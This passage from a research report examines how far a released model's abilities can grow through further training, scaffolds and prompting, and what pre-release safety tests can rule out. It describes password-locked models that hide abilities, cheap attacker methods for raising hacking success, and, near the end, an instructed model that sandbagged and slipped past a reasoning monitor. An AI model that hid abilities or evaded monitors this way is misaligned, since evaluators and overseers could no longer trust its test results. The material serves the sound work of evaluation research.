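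In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Anthropic had limited that model's release because of its ability to build attacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). About five weeks after CAISI's report, Z.ai had a model on the old base that scored 54.4% on the same benchmark. The two testers ran the benchmark differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but a safety margin based on GLM-5.2's score would have had to be very wide to allow for such a jump.

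#### What the case shows about released weights

GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two months when Z.ai launched its successor. If the model card is right, those weights already contained everything the successor gained from pre-training, so nobody needed to repeat that stage, which is the most expensive. This is strong evidence that later gains can be large enough to matter. It also weakens the case for generalizing from gpt-oss that little is left to gain once a developer has trained a model thoroughly for agent work.

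The case is weaker evidence that releasing GLM-5.2 was dangerous. Z.ai did the training itself, and it would have had the base model even if it had not published the weights. The result shows what an actor with Z.ai's budget, staff and training system could achieve. An outsider with the same weights but fewer of those resources might have got only a fraction of the gain.

### What an outsider would need

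Software is probably not the main obstacle. Z.ai used two open-source technologies, slime and SAO, to train GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes infrastructure that generates attempts separately from training, so that neither delays the other. But keeping such a system stable across many chips takes engineers who have done it before.

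The hardware is expensive but can be rented. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the German trade press, puts the minimum memory for running the model at 217 gigabytes. By a common rule of thumb, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 12,000 gigabytes for 753 billion weights. That would fill about 150 H100 chips, not counting the memory needed to generate attempts. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips would cost about $216,000 a month. Low-rank adapters would reduce the memory needed, while generating long agent attempts would raise the cost. Z.ai could have spent many times more, but the model card gives no figure.

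Training tasks may be the hardest thing to obtain. Z.ai needed more environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, design the reward signals too. It accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work. It also had to look for ways the model could earn rewards without doing the work. By comparison, OpenAI's hacking study had 264 exercises.

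The number and variety of tasks might explain why the two efforts ended so differently, although the models also differ in size and a year of progress separates them. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mainly at general agent work, and GLM-5.3's score on long command-line tasks rose sixfold as its exploitation scores also rose. Much of GLM-5.3's hacking gain may therefore have come from getting better at long tasks of any kind. If so, an outsider who trained a model only on hacking would gain less, and a broad programme would cost more. But a company with no interest in hacking could produce a dangerous model through broad training for ordinary software work.

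Task building is also getting easier to automate, because the agents that build environments are themselves models that others can use. The *GLM-5.3* card reports that the score on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can post-train another model, rose from 31.7 to 39.8 between the two versions. Outsiders may not have to create all the training material themselves. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that the outputs of stronger hosted models can be used to train weaker open ones.

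For now, other AI companies, well-funded start-ups and governments are the most likely to repeat what Z.ai did. A small criminal group could pay to remove a model's refusals but would struggle to organise months of reinforcement learning. It might not need to, because anyone can use the result once a capable organisation publishes it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do more safety work, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and then released them on 28 August. From that day, anyone who wanted the stronger version could download it instead of training GLM-5.2 themselves.

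## How large the gains are and whether they are shrinking

Better prompts and scaffolds, larger token budgets and further training raise scores on different tests, and a ten-point gain may mean much more on one test than on another. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues made such gains comparable by converting them into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect.

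### The compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps. One of the paper's examples is a 2021 experiment in which GPT-3 models solved school mathematics problems.

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique. Here the model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to give correct answers.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the technique. The small model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, a fine-tuned copy of it (the verifier) rated them, and the solution with the highest rating became the answer.
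3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters had taken about 26 times as much training compute as the small one. Without a verifier, it still scored lower than the small model did with one, so C′ was more than 26 times C.
4. Divide C′ by C. The compute-equivalent gain of the verifier is more than 26.

Training the verifier took only about 0.05% as much computing as the original training, but each answer then cost about 200 times as much to produce. Davidson and colleagues worked out similar figures for other techniques:

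| Technique | Tasks | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
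| LATS, an agent that searches through many attempts | Short programs | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier | School mathematics | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Science and mathematics | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In a shorter summary, Davidson and colleagues estimated that a typical gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a gain equivalent to five times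 the compute matches roughly a year of that growth on the test in question.

Someone who knows how fast a score rises with training compute can convert a compute-equivalent gain into points. If ten times as much compute adds 15 points, a compute-equivalent gain of G adds 15 × log₁₀ G points, which is about 10 points for a gain of 5 and about 20 points for a gain of 20. A model that had scored 15 points below a capability threshold would then cross it with a gain of 20 but not with a gain of 5.

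### Why the gains cannot simply be multiplied

A technique can help a lot with one kind of task and not at all with another. Toolformer's gain was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute in mathematics and more than 7 times on one set of general questions. In translation the gain was about 1, which means no improvement, even though the model had a translation tool. Extra training compute usually improves a model at most things, so a small model with a calculator does not match a model trained with 20 times the compute overall.

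Many of the figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could compare only models that others had already tested. In the verifier example, the largest model still lost to the small one, so the true gain could be 30 or 300. When they had results for models of different sizes, they sometimes fitted a line to them, but the answer then depended heavily on its slope. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training compute, which gives

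10^(39/15) ≈ 400

If ten times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points instead of 15, the gain would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues call their estimate very uncertain. A very high figure may only mean that more training compute hardly improves the score on that test.

Other figures are probably too high. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was easy to beat because it had too little training for its size. With data from another family of models, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven sets of questions. On an eighth set, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimation method gave no meaningful answer. Researchers may also report the benchmarks on which their technique looks best.

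The gains in the table can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different tasks and techniques used on the same task often correct the same mistakes. Multiplying the minimum gains for tools, solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier would give more than 120,000. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode combined six enhancements, which together had a compute-equivalent gain of only about 6. Added one after another to a model with 1 billion parameters, they raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six accounted for nearly all of the rise, and the score fell slightly after three of the others. Fine-tuning on scientific papers had an estimated gain of 5 on GSM8K, and adding majority voting over many answers raised the total only to 6. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

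The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function f(C), where the better method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match the old method's performance with C. A figure measured on a small model in 2021 may not hold for a model trained with thousands of times more compute.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its techniques date from the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and developers have since built many of them into their own training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency about threefold a year. The estimate includes developers' work on a base model before release, so it does not measure how fast a model improves after release.

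### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to separate what a developer adds from what outsiders can add later. It used 195 tasks from 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, estimating unknown quantities and answering difficult science questions using a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed, and scores had levelled off by that point.

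METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold. The base model, helped by an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added to METR's best agent.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It first switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at each step, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

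The 30% and the 38% each had a 95% margin of error of about six points. If the two errors were independent, the true gain from scaffolding could have been from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it seemed hard to make a model dramatically more capable once someone had competently fine-tuned it as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

METR gave two reasons its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo solved at least one task. It also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so part of the 25-point rise may reflect a poor starting point.

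It also had several reasons to think the estimates too low:

- The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI might have trained less and which could therefore have more room to improve.
- METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised training and probably changed only a small part of the model. Someone with the weights might have done much better.
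- It left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks.
- It had developed its scaffold mainly for GPT-4 and reused it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The difference between the two models may therefore look too large, and elicitation too small beside it.

Two open-source agents that were popular at the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. An outsider's first attempt at a better scaffold can easily make a model perform worse.

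### Strong models that build scaffolds for others

An August 2026 study by Qian and colleagues found much larger gains from scaffolds alone. They had strong "builder" models write scaffolds for two fixed target models, GPT-5.4-mini and the more capable Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests were four sets of questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. Builders could practise on 5% of the questions, and 3,900 hidden ones decided the final score. Five builders made three scaffolds for each target, with these average results:

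| Test | GPT-5.4-mini, before and after | Gemini 3.5 Flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM (did someone notice a change?) | 0.50 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| MMToM-QA (goals inferred from actions) | 0.41 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM (interactions between people) | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Average | 0.488 → 0.750 | 0.761 → 0.871 |

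The weaker target gained 26 points and the stronger one 11. When Qian and colleagues averaged each builder's results on each test, the weaker target never scored worse than before, while the stronger one did in 9 of 20 cases. Their explanation is that scaffolds help most where a model still makes errors that they can correct, and that extra rules can spoil answers that were already right.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model at 0.98 can gain at most 0.02. As a share of the possible improvement, the average gains were nearly the same, at 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But almost all of the stronger model's gain came from BigToM, where both models were only guessing between two options before they had a scaffold. Guessing is strange for a model that scores 0.98 on another test of the same kind, which suggests that the plain prompt was at fault.

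Builders also wrote rules that exploited regularities in the questions to answer them without the target model. In one run that scored 0.879, rules answered nearly every question, so the score is almost no evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do. An attacker with access to the builder could use it directly instead of GPT-5.4-mini. However, GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote for itself, so a stronger builder was not always necessary.

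These results aren't directly comparable to METR's eight points. Qian and colleagues started from a plain prompt and worked on questions with exploitable patterns, whereas METR started from a working agent and tested it on tasks it had not used during development. Together, the two studies suggest that the first reasonable scaffold adds far more than later refinements.

### Commercial coding agents against simple scaffolds

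By 2026 companies had put years of engineering into coding agents, and some observers thought METR's simple scaffolds were out of date. The critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it because it tested models in its own software.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest and rate several possible actions before each step. METR then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data to see how much they depended on chance.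 Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, no better than a coin toss, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

When METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. Other features of the comparison may have held the commercial agents back. Their makers designed them for use with a person who checks the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. METR also used the general GPT-5 model rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex.

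*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for software work that requires exploring a large codebase, found that models did notably better in their developers' own agents than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that issues one command at a time. They also explored, searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in Claude Code or Codex as in mini-SWE-agent. The choice of baseline may explain much of the disagreement. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% in a scaffold with more tools and 63.7% in Anthropic's own scaffold. The comparison is not fully controlled, but nearly all of the gain came from replacing the minimal scaffold with one that has ordinary tools.

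### The case that less is left to find

According to one view, developers now train into their models what users once had to add. A model that has practised thousands of long tasks already plans, checks its work and tries again, so a scaffold that tells it to do these things changes little. If so, the gains of 2022 and 2023 were large because developers were releasing models with much of their ability still unused.

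Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested how much scaffolding helps in machine-learning competitions, where an agent has up to 24 hours to build the best predictive model it can. Letting the AI model read files and run commands produced by far the largest improvement. They then tried helper agents, three agents working in parallel, and different ways of searching through solutions, but none gave a significant advantage over a single long session. When the three agents could also message each other, they won medals in 33% of competitions, compared with 56% for one agent alone.

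They also ran four published scaffolds built for this kind of work. With GLM-5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of competitions, and the best of the four scaffolds won them in 47.1%. An elaborate scaffold beat the plain session on average only with a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and that difference was within the margin of error. Elaborate scaffolds may still save money. One used about $2 of tokens per run, compared with $12 for the plain session, though the rented chip cost more than either.

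Gains from better prompts show a similar decline. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), an elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o's score on 100 problems from 88% to 97% but left GPT-5 at 97%. Simple step-by-step prompting added five points for GPT-4o and two for GPT-5. But GPT-5 could gain at most three points, so the test could not have shown a large gain.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has the same problem with its overall scores, but it also reports results on 51 hard tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in each of three scaffolds, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. A weaker model, Inkling, solved 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another. The choice of scaffold made little difference to the two stronger models, and a lack of room to improve can't fully explain this, because both failed several of the tasks in every scaffold.

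### The case that much is left

Those who disagree argue that developers have strong reasons to draw out all the ability they can in programming and office work, which earn them money, but much less reason to do so for designing pathogens. Some developers remove material on pathogen design from the training data. The studies that found the smallest gains from scaffolds mostly tested programming and related work, where this side would also expect little room for further gains.

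Hacking is an intermediate case because it draws on the same skills as programming. OpenAI added little to gpt-oss by training it on hacking exercises. But within two months of releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had more than doubled the model's exploitation score with more post-training on the same base model. That gain came from training, not scaffolds, so scaffolds could now add little even if training still adds a lot.

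Stronger models may also be able to use scaffolds that weaker ones cannot. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that larger models often gained more from enhancements. In Google's Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo benefited greatly from tools that barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. *HarnessX* (2026) found that automatically written changes to a scaffold improved results on programming tasks only for models strong enough to act on them.

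*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) directly tested a prediction, made before collecting data, that better models depend less on their scaffold. It ran five models in three scaffolds on general assistant tasks such as finding information on the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, the largest difference for any model. The prediction was wrong for the Claude family on these tasks, though GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

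The 28-point difference needs some caution because it leaves out the many Opus runs that a software fault interrupted. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so a scaffold that made them plan may have made up for a feature that users would normally switch on. On the easier tasks, Opus's scores differed by only 3 points between scaffolds when the interrupted runs were left out.

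Gains can also become more important in practice even as they shrink in percentage points. When a single error can ruin a long task, raising reliability per step from 90% to 95% adds about 7 steps to the length of task that a model completes half the time, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it measures task length, so METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex have no clear advantage is more informative than a comparison of scores near 100%.

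For ordinary programming, the evidence suggests that a strong model in a competent scaffold gains little from a more elaborate scaffold. The evidence is much weaker for dangerous tasks that developers do not train for, and GLM-5.3 is a recent counterexample to the idea that further training adds little.

### What would settle the dispute

Most of the evidence compares several scaffolds at a single point in time, but the argument about released models concerns what happens to the same weights over months or years. The most useful experiment would therefore keep a model fixed and retest it with the best methods of each later date. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) calls for experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold. It points out that developers mostly reassess their models after new training, and less often when someone finds a better way to use an old one.

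*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) comes close to such an experiment. It ran one open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, through 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code, attempting 50 programming tasks twice with each release. Brilliantov and colleagues report that it found no statistically significant improvement. This is evidence against steady gains from ordinary software updates, but a study with 50 tasks could have missed a gain of several points. It also followed a single product rather than the best scaffold available at each date, and the product's makers may have been working on speed or convenience.

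A better test would include models from several generations and use hacking and biology tasks alongside ordinary programming. The tasks would need to be hard enough that no model came near a perfect score, and the people improving the scaffolds would not see them beforehand. Each model would get the same budget, and researchers would report the gains from scaffolds alone separately from those from further training. They would also run a much weaker model in the same scaffolds as a control.

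The first view would be right if the gain in the year after release became smaller with each generation of models, on dangerous tasks as well as commercial ones. If it shrank only in programming, developers would have good reason to expect further gains in the areas they train least. If gains from scaffolds shrank while gains from further training held steady, releasing weights would matter more, because users of a hosted model can train it only if the provider lets them.

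## What a test before release can and cannot rule out

A developer relies on tests to decide whether to release a model, before anyone knows how much other people's methods will improve. If the model succeeds at a task in testing, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may only have needed a better prompt, better tools or a higher token limit.

A failure is still informative if a model with the ability would probably have passed the test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a model without it never passes. If a model with the ability passes 90% of the time, a failure lowers the tester's estimate from 50% to about 9%. If it passes only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to only about 44%.

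Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general formula. If n independent trials all fail to produce harmful output, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

where q₁ is the chance that a trial produces harmful output from a dangerous model, and q₀ is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failed trial cuts the odds ninefold. If a fixed set of prompts gets harmful output from a dangerous model once in 1,000 tries, and from an acceptable one half as often, about 4,400 harmless responses are needed to cut the odds as much. A better method is therefore worth far more than a longer list of prompts.

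The trials also have to be independent. If a model needs a tool to produce a dangerous output and the testers left that tool out, repeating the test a thousand times won't show that the model can produce it. Kaur points out that harmless results are almost no evidence of whether another elicitation method could produce the output. METR (2024) similarly says in its guidelines for evaluators that it is hard to put an upper limit on what a model might do with clever prompts and tools, even if nobody can steal and fine-tune it.

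In the online discussion *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, one contributor distinguishes strict guarantees, which would hold even against future techniques, from probabilistic forecasts. For a forecast, testers estimate a range for what the model will be able to do, and agree in advance on a level that the top of the range, such as its 95% upper limit, must not exceed.

### The assumptions behind an upper limit

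Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what testers must assume to treat a score as an upper limit on a model's capability. Testers usually cannot run the dangerous task, so they build a safer task that resembles it, get the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate. This assumes that performance on the safer task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

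Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates what people could get a model to do by building scaffolds for it or fine-tuning it. A red team (testers who act as attackers) stands in for the people who might misuse the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do by itself when real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. For this estimate, the developer replaces the model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could.

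A red team's failure sets an upper limit on what attackers could achieve only if the team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Redwood describes this as mainly a comparison of labour and skill. Generalization-bounding elicitation requires testers to rule out every likely reason the model would do worse in the test than in use. The model might underperform deliberately, or it might still avoid harmful tasks after being trained not to refuse them.

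A less obvious reason a test can underestimate a model is that models learn to imitate people. Redwood mentions AI agents that checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did on the same research tasks. If testers train such an agent on human demonstrations, it may learn to work in a way that suits people better than it suits the agent, and the test will then underestimate what it can do.

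Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task can remove such underperformance, but only if the model also underperforms during training. In Redwood's example, a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training may not correct it.

All these arguments apply to a deployment that stays the same. Redwood thinks a developer probably cannot assemble a red team that represents the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving. A developer whose model stays on secure servers can test it again and respond.

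### Models that hide an ability until they see a password

To judge how much to trust a test that doesn't find an ability, testers need to know how often their methods bring out abilities a model does have. They can't learn this from ordinary models, because nobody knows the most those models can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore built models with abilities they had hidden themselves.

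The researchers fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. The main tasks were writing programs, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

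| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good solutions to programming and mathematics problems | Often a single example | Recovered most of the hidden performance |
| Fine-tuning on correct multiple-choice answers | A few hundred examples | Recovered most of it |
| Fine-tuning on good explanations of mistakes in code | Few examples | Improved quickly but never reached the level with the password |
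| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions | Any number | Often stayed far below the hidden level |
| Reinforcement learning, when the locked model was sometimes right | Up to 32,000 graded attempts | Recovered most of it in programming and explaining mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning, when the locked model gave random output | The same | Failed |

Good examples worked so well partly because the model already had the skill, and training only had to show it which of two ways of answering to use. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked different subjects with different passwords, training on one subject usually unlocked the others, but training on a subject they had never locked did not help much. Testers who would rather not train a model on dangerous material may therefore miss a hidden ability if they fine-tune only on harmless tasks from another field.

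Poor examples are a common problem. For the most advanced abilities, the best available demonstrations may come from an older model. In 2024 Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test its biological and hacking abilities, among others. Greenblatt and colleagues say their results weaken the conclusions testers can draw from such tests.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, but it does need the model to succeed sometimes. When locked models imitated a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, they produced few correct solutions for training to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues also had difficulty getting PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to work at all. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure that did not reflect the model's ability.

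Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than those in the locked models, which learned a simple password rule through fine-tuning late in their training. In a separate experiment with tiny models, those trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The study also covers only abilities that the right prompt could have brought out. It helps estimate what testers miss on the day of the test, but it cannot show how much later tools, scaffolds or long training runs will add.

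### The Princeton experiment with eight hours of computing

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, looked at testing from the attacker's side. They argued that most assessments of hacking ability test a fixed agent, whereas an attacker can keep improving it. They gave their imaginary attacker five freedoms:

1. Make repeated attempts at each task.
2. Allow the agent more actions in each attempt.
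3. Have the model rewrite its prompt after a failure.
4. Fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts.
5. Have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, such as how the agent plans and uses tools.

The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside expertise, so all the improvement had to come from the model itself and automatic feedback on whether an attempt had worked. Even so, eight hours on one H100 chip raised the success rate on the InterCode-CTF exercises by at least 23 percentage points, to more than 81%.

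The higher figure allows many attempts, so it applies to an attacker who can copy a program and attack it on their own computer, but not to one who faces a login page that locks an account after a few failures.

After fine-tuning on just 33 of its own successful runs, the model improved on exercises it had not trained on. Training for twice as long made its solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

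Wei and colleagues compared these freedoms with those allowed in earlier evaluations. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 allowed 10 attempts and varied the number of actions, up to 100. None of these evaluations included the other three freedoms.

At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and actions until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. Even then, a different method may raise the score further. For example, an evaluator who only repeats the same prompt could see the score level off even when having the model rewrite the prompt would still raise it.

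### A red team against all later users

Suppose 100 testers each spend 40 hours a week on a model for the four weeks before release, or 16,000 hours in total. If a million people then use the model and one in a hundred spends ten hours trying to make it do more, those users put in 100,000 hours. Much of their work will be repetitive, but they will also bring knowledge and ideas that the testers lack. Riegler and colleagues point out that outsiders may have a better scaffold, more computing or different intuitions about what a model is good at.

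Redwood replies that the users who want to cause serious harm are a much smaller group. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to use a model, and each member is probably more skilled. Redwood concedes that the team cannot match the whole open-source community. But when that community publishes a better scaffold, the red team can read about it as easily as a terrorist can, so the team keeps its advantage over terrorists.

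This reply works only if the team keeps testing after release. A score from before release doesn't account for a scaffold published eight months later. By then a lone attacker may still have little money and skill, but can use methods that took other people thousands of hours to develop. The appropriate comparison for a test before release is therefore an attacker with a small budget and next year's published methods. The testers compare even less favorably with a government, which could employ a larger team than the developer's.

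Riegler and colleagues conclude that providers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. They also want developers to run elicitation tests before releasing open weights.

### Giving testers more than attackers will have

Testers can give themselves advantages that later users may lack. They can turn off the filters around a hosted model, fine-tune it when customers can't, and spend more on each task than most criminals could. They can also use a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to comply with all requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes such models as important for testing dangerous abilities. If a model fails at a dangerous task even with these advantages, attackers without them will probably fail too, at least for a while.

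People can also help the model during a test. According to Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, outside testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 before its release. Instead, they sometimes had a person choose the best of several options the model proposed, or correct the kinds of mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove. If the model still failed, the problem was probably more fundamental. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends such help in small tests, for example when a refusal or a software failure stops an agent for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. But a skilled helper may contribute some of that ability, and the result would then overstate what the model could do for a novice.

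Each advantage protects against only some later developments. A test without refusals accounts for people who will find a way around them, but not for better scaffolds. A large token budget accounts for attackers who will be able to afford the same amount when computing gets cheaper. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task accounts for the most later developments. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) observes that the developer has a stronger case that the model is safe if even reinforcement learning cannot bring out an ability.

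Even that case may not last long. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation score within two months of release, so a test using Z.ai's own methods from June could have missed what the model would achieve by August. A test sets a useful upper limit only if the testers' advantage is larger than the improvement that follows.

### How often developers test the strongest version

For *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler searched AI companies' public reports for tests of task-specific models, which a developer trains to be as good as possible at one dangerous ability. Only OpenAI had committed to testing them, and Adler found limited evidence that it had done so. A commenter who helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning then that the tests would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. By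 the commenter's account, colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would come later.

Other reviews found similar gaps. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on whether they could show that their elicitation matched the efforts of likely attackers. One company received 50% on this point because it listed suitable methods, including fine-tuning, but did not explain why they would be enough.

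OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025 was the kind of test Adler wanted. More recent reports on hosted models show that developers now often test versions of these models that don't refuse requests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run an online influence campaign autonomously. Anthropic also used a helpful-only model in the same kind of test for Mythos 5.1 in September.

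OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can distort a score. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. On three other biology tests, the same adjustment added 4 to 15 points but did not move any score across its warning level.

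OpenAI calls the adjusted figure a conservative upper bound, but it accounts only for ability that refusals could have hidden. Wrong answers still count as wrong, although a better prompt or more training might have corrected some of them. The non-profit SecureBio, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, left refused questions out of its scores. By that method, the score on the 60-question test would be about 86%.

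For some tests of more advanced biological design, OpenAI ran both the standard model and a helpful-only version. The helpful-only version was slightly better at predicting which viruses would enter cells, but worse at predicting how changes to a protein would affect its function, scoring 0.35 to the standard model's 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher result. A helpful-only version is not always the most capable one, so testers who use only that version can also underestimate a model.

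OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds but describes all the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. It lists further fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds among the things that could bring out more.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, and a monitor that read its written reasoning noticed fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all the deliberate errors of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows that GPT-6 Astra can hide its ability when told to, not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch sandbagging reliably.

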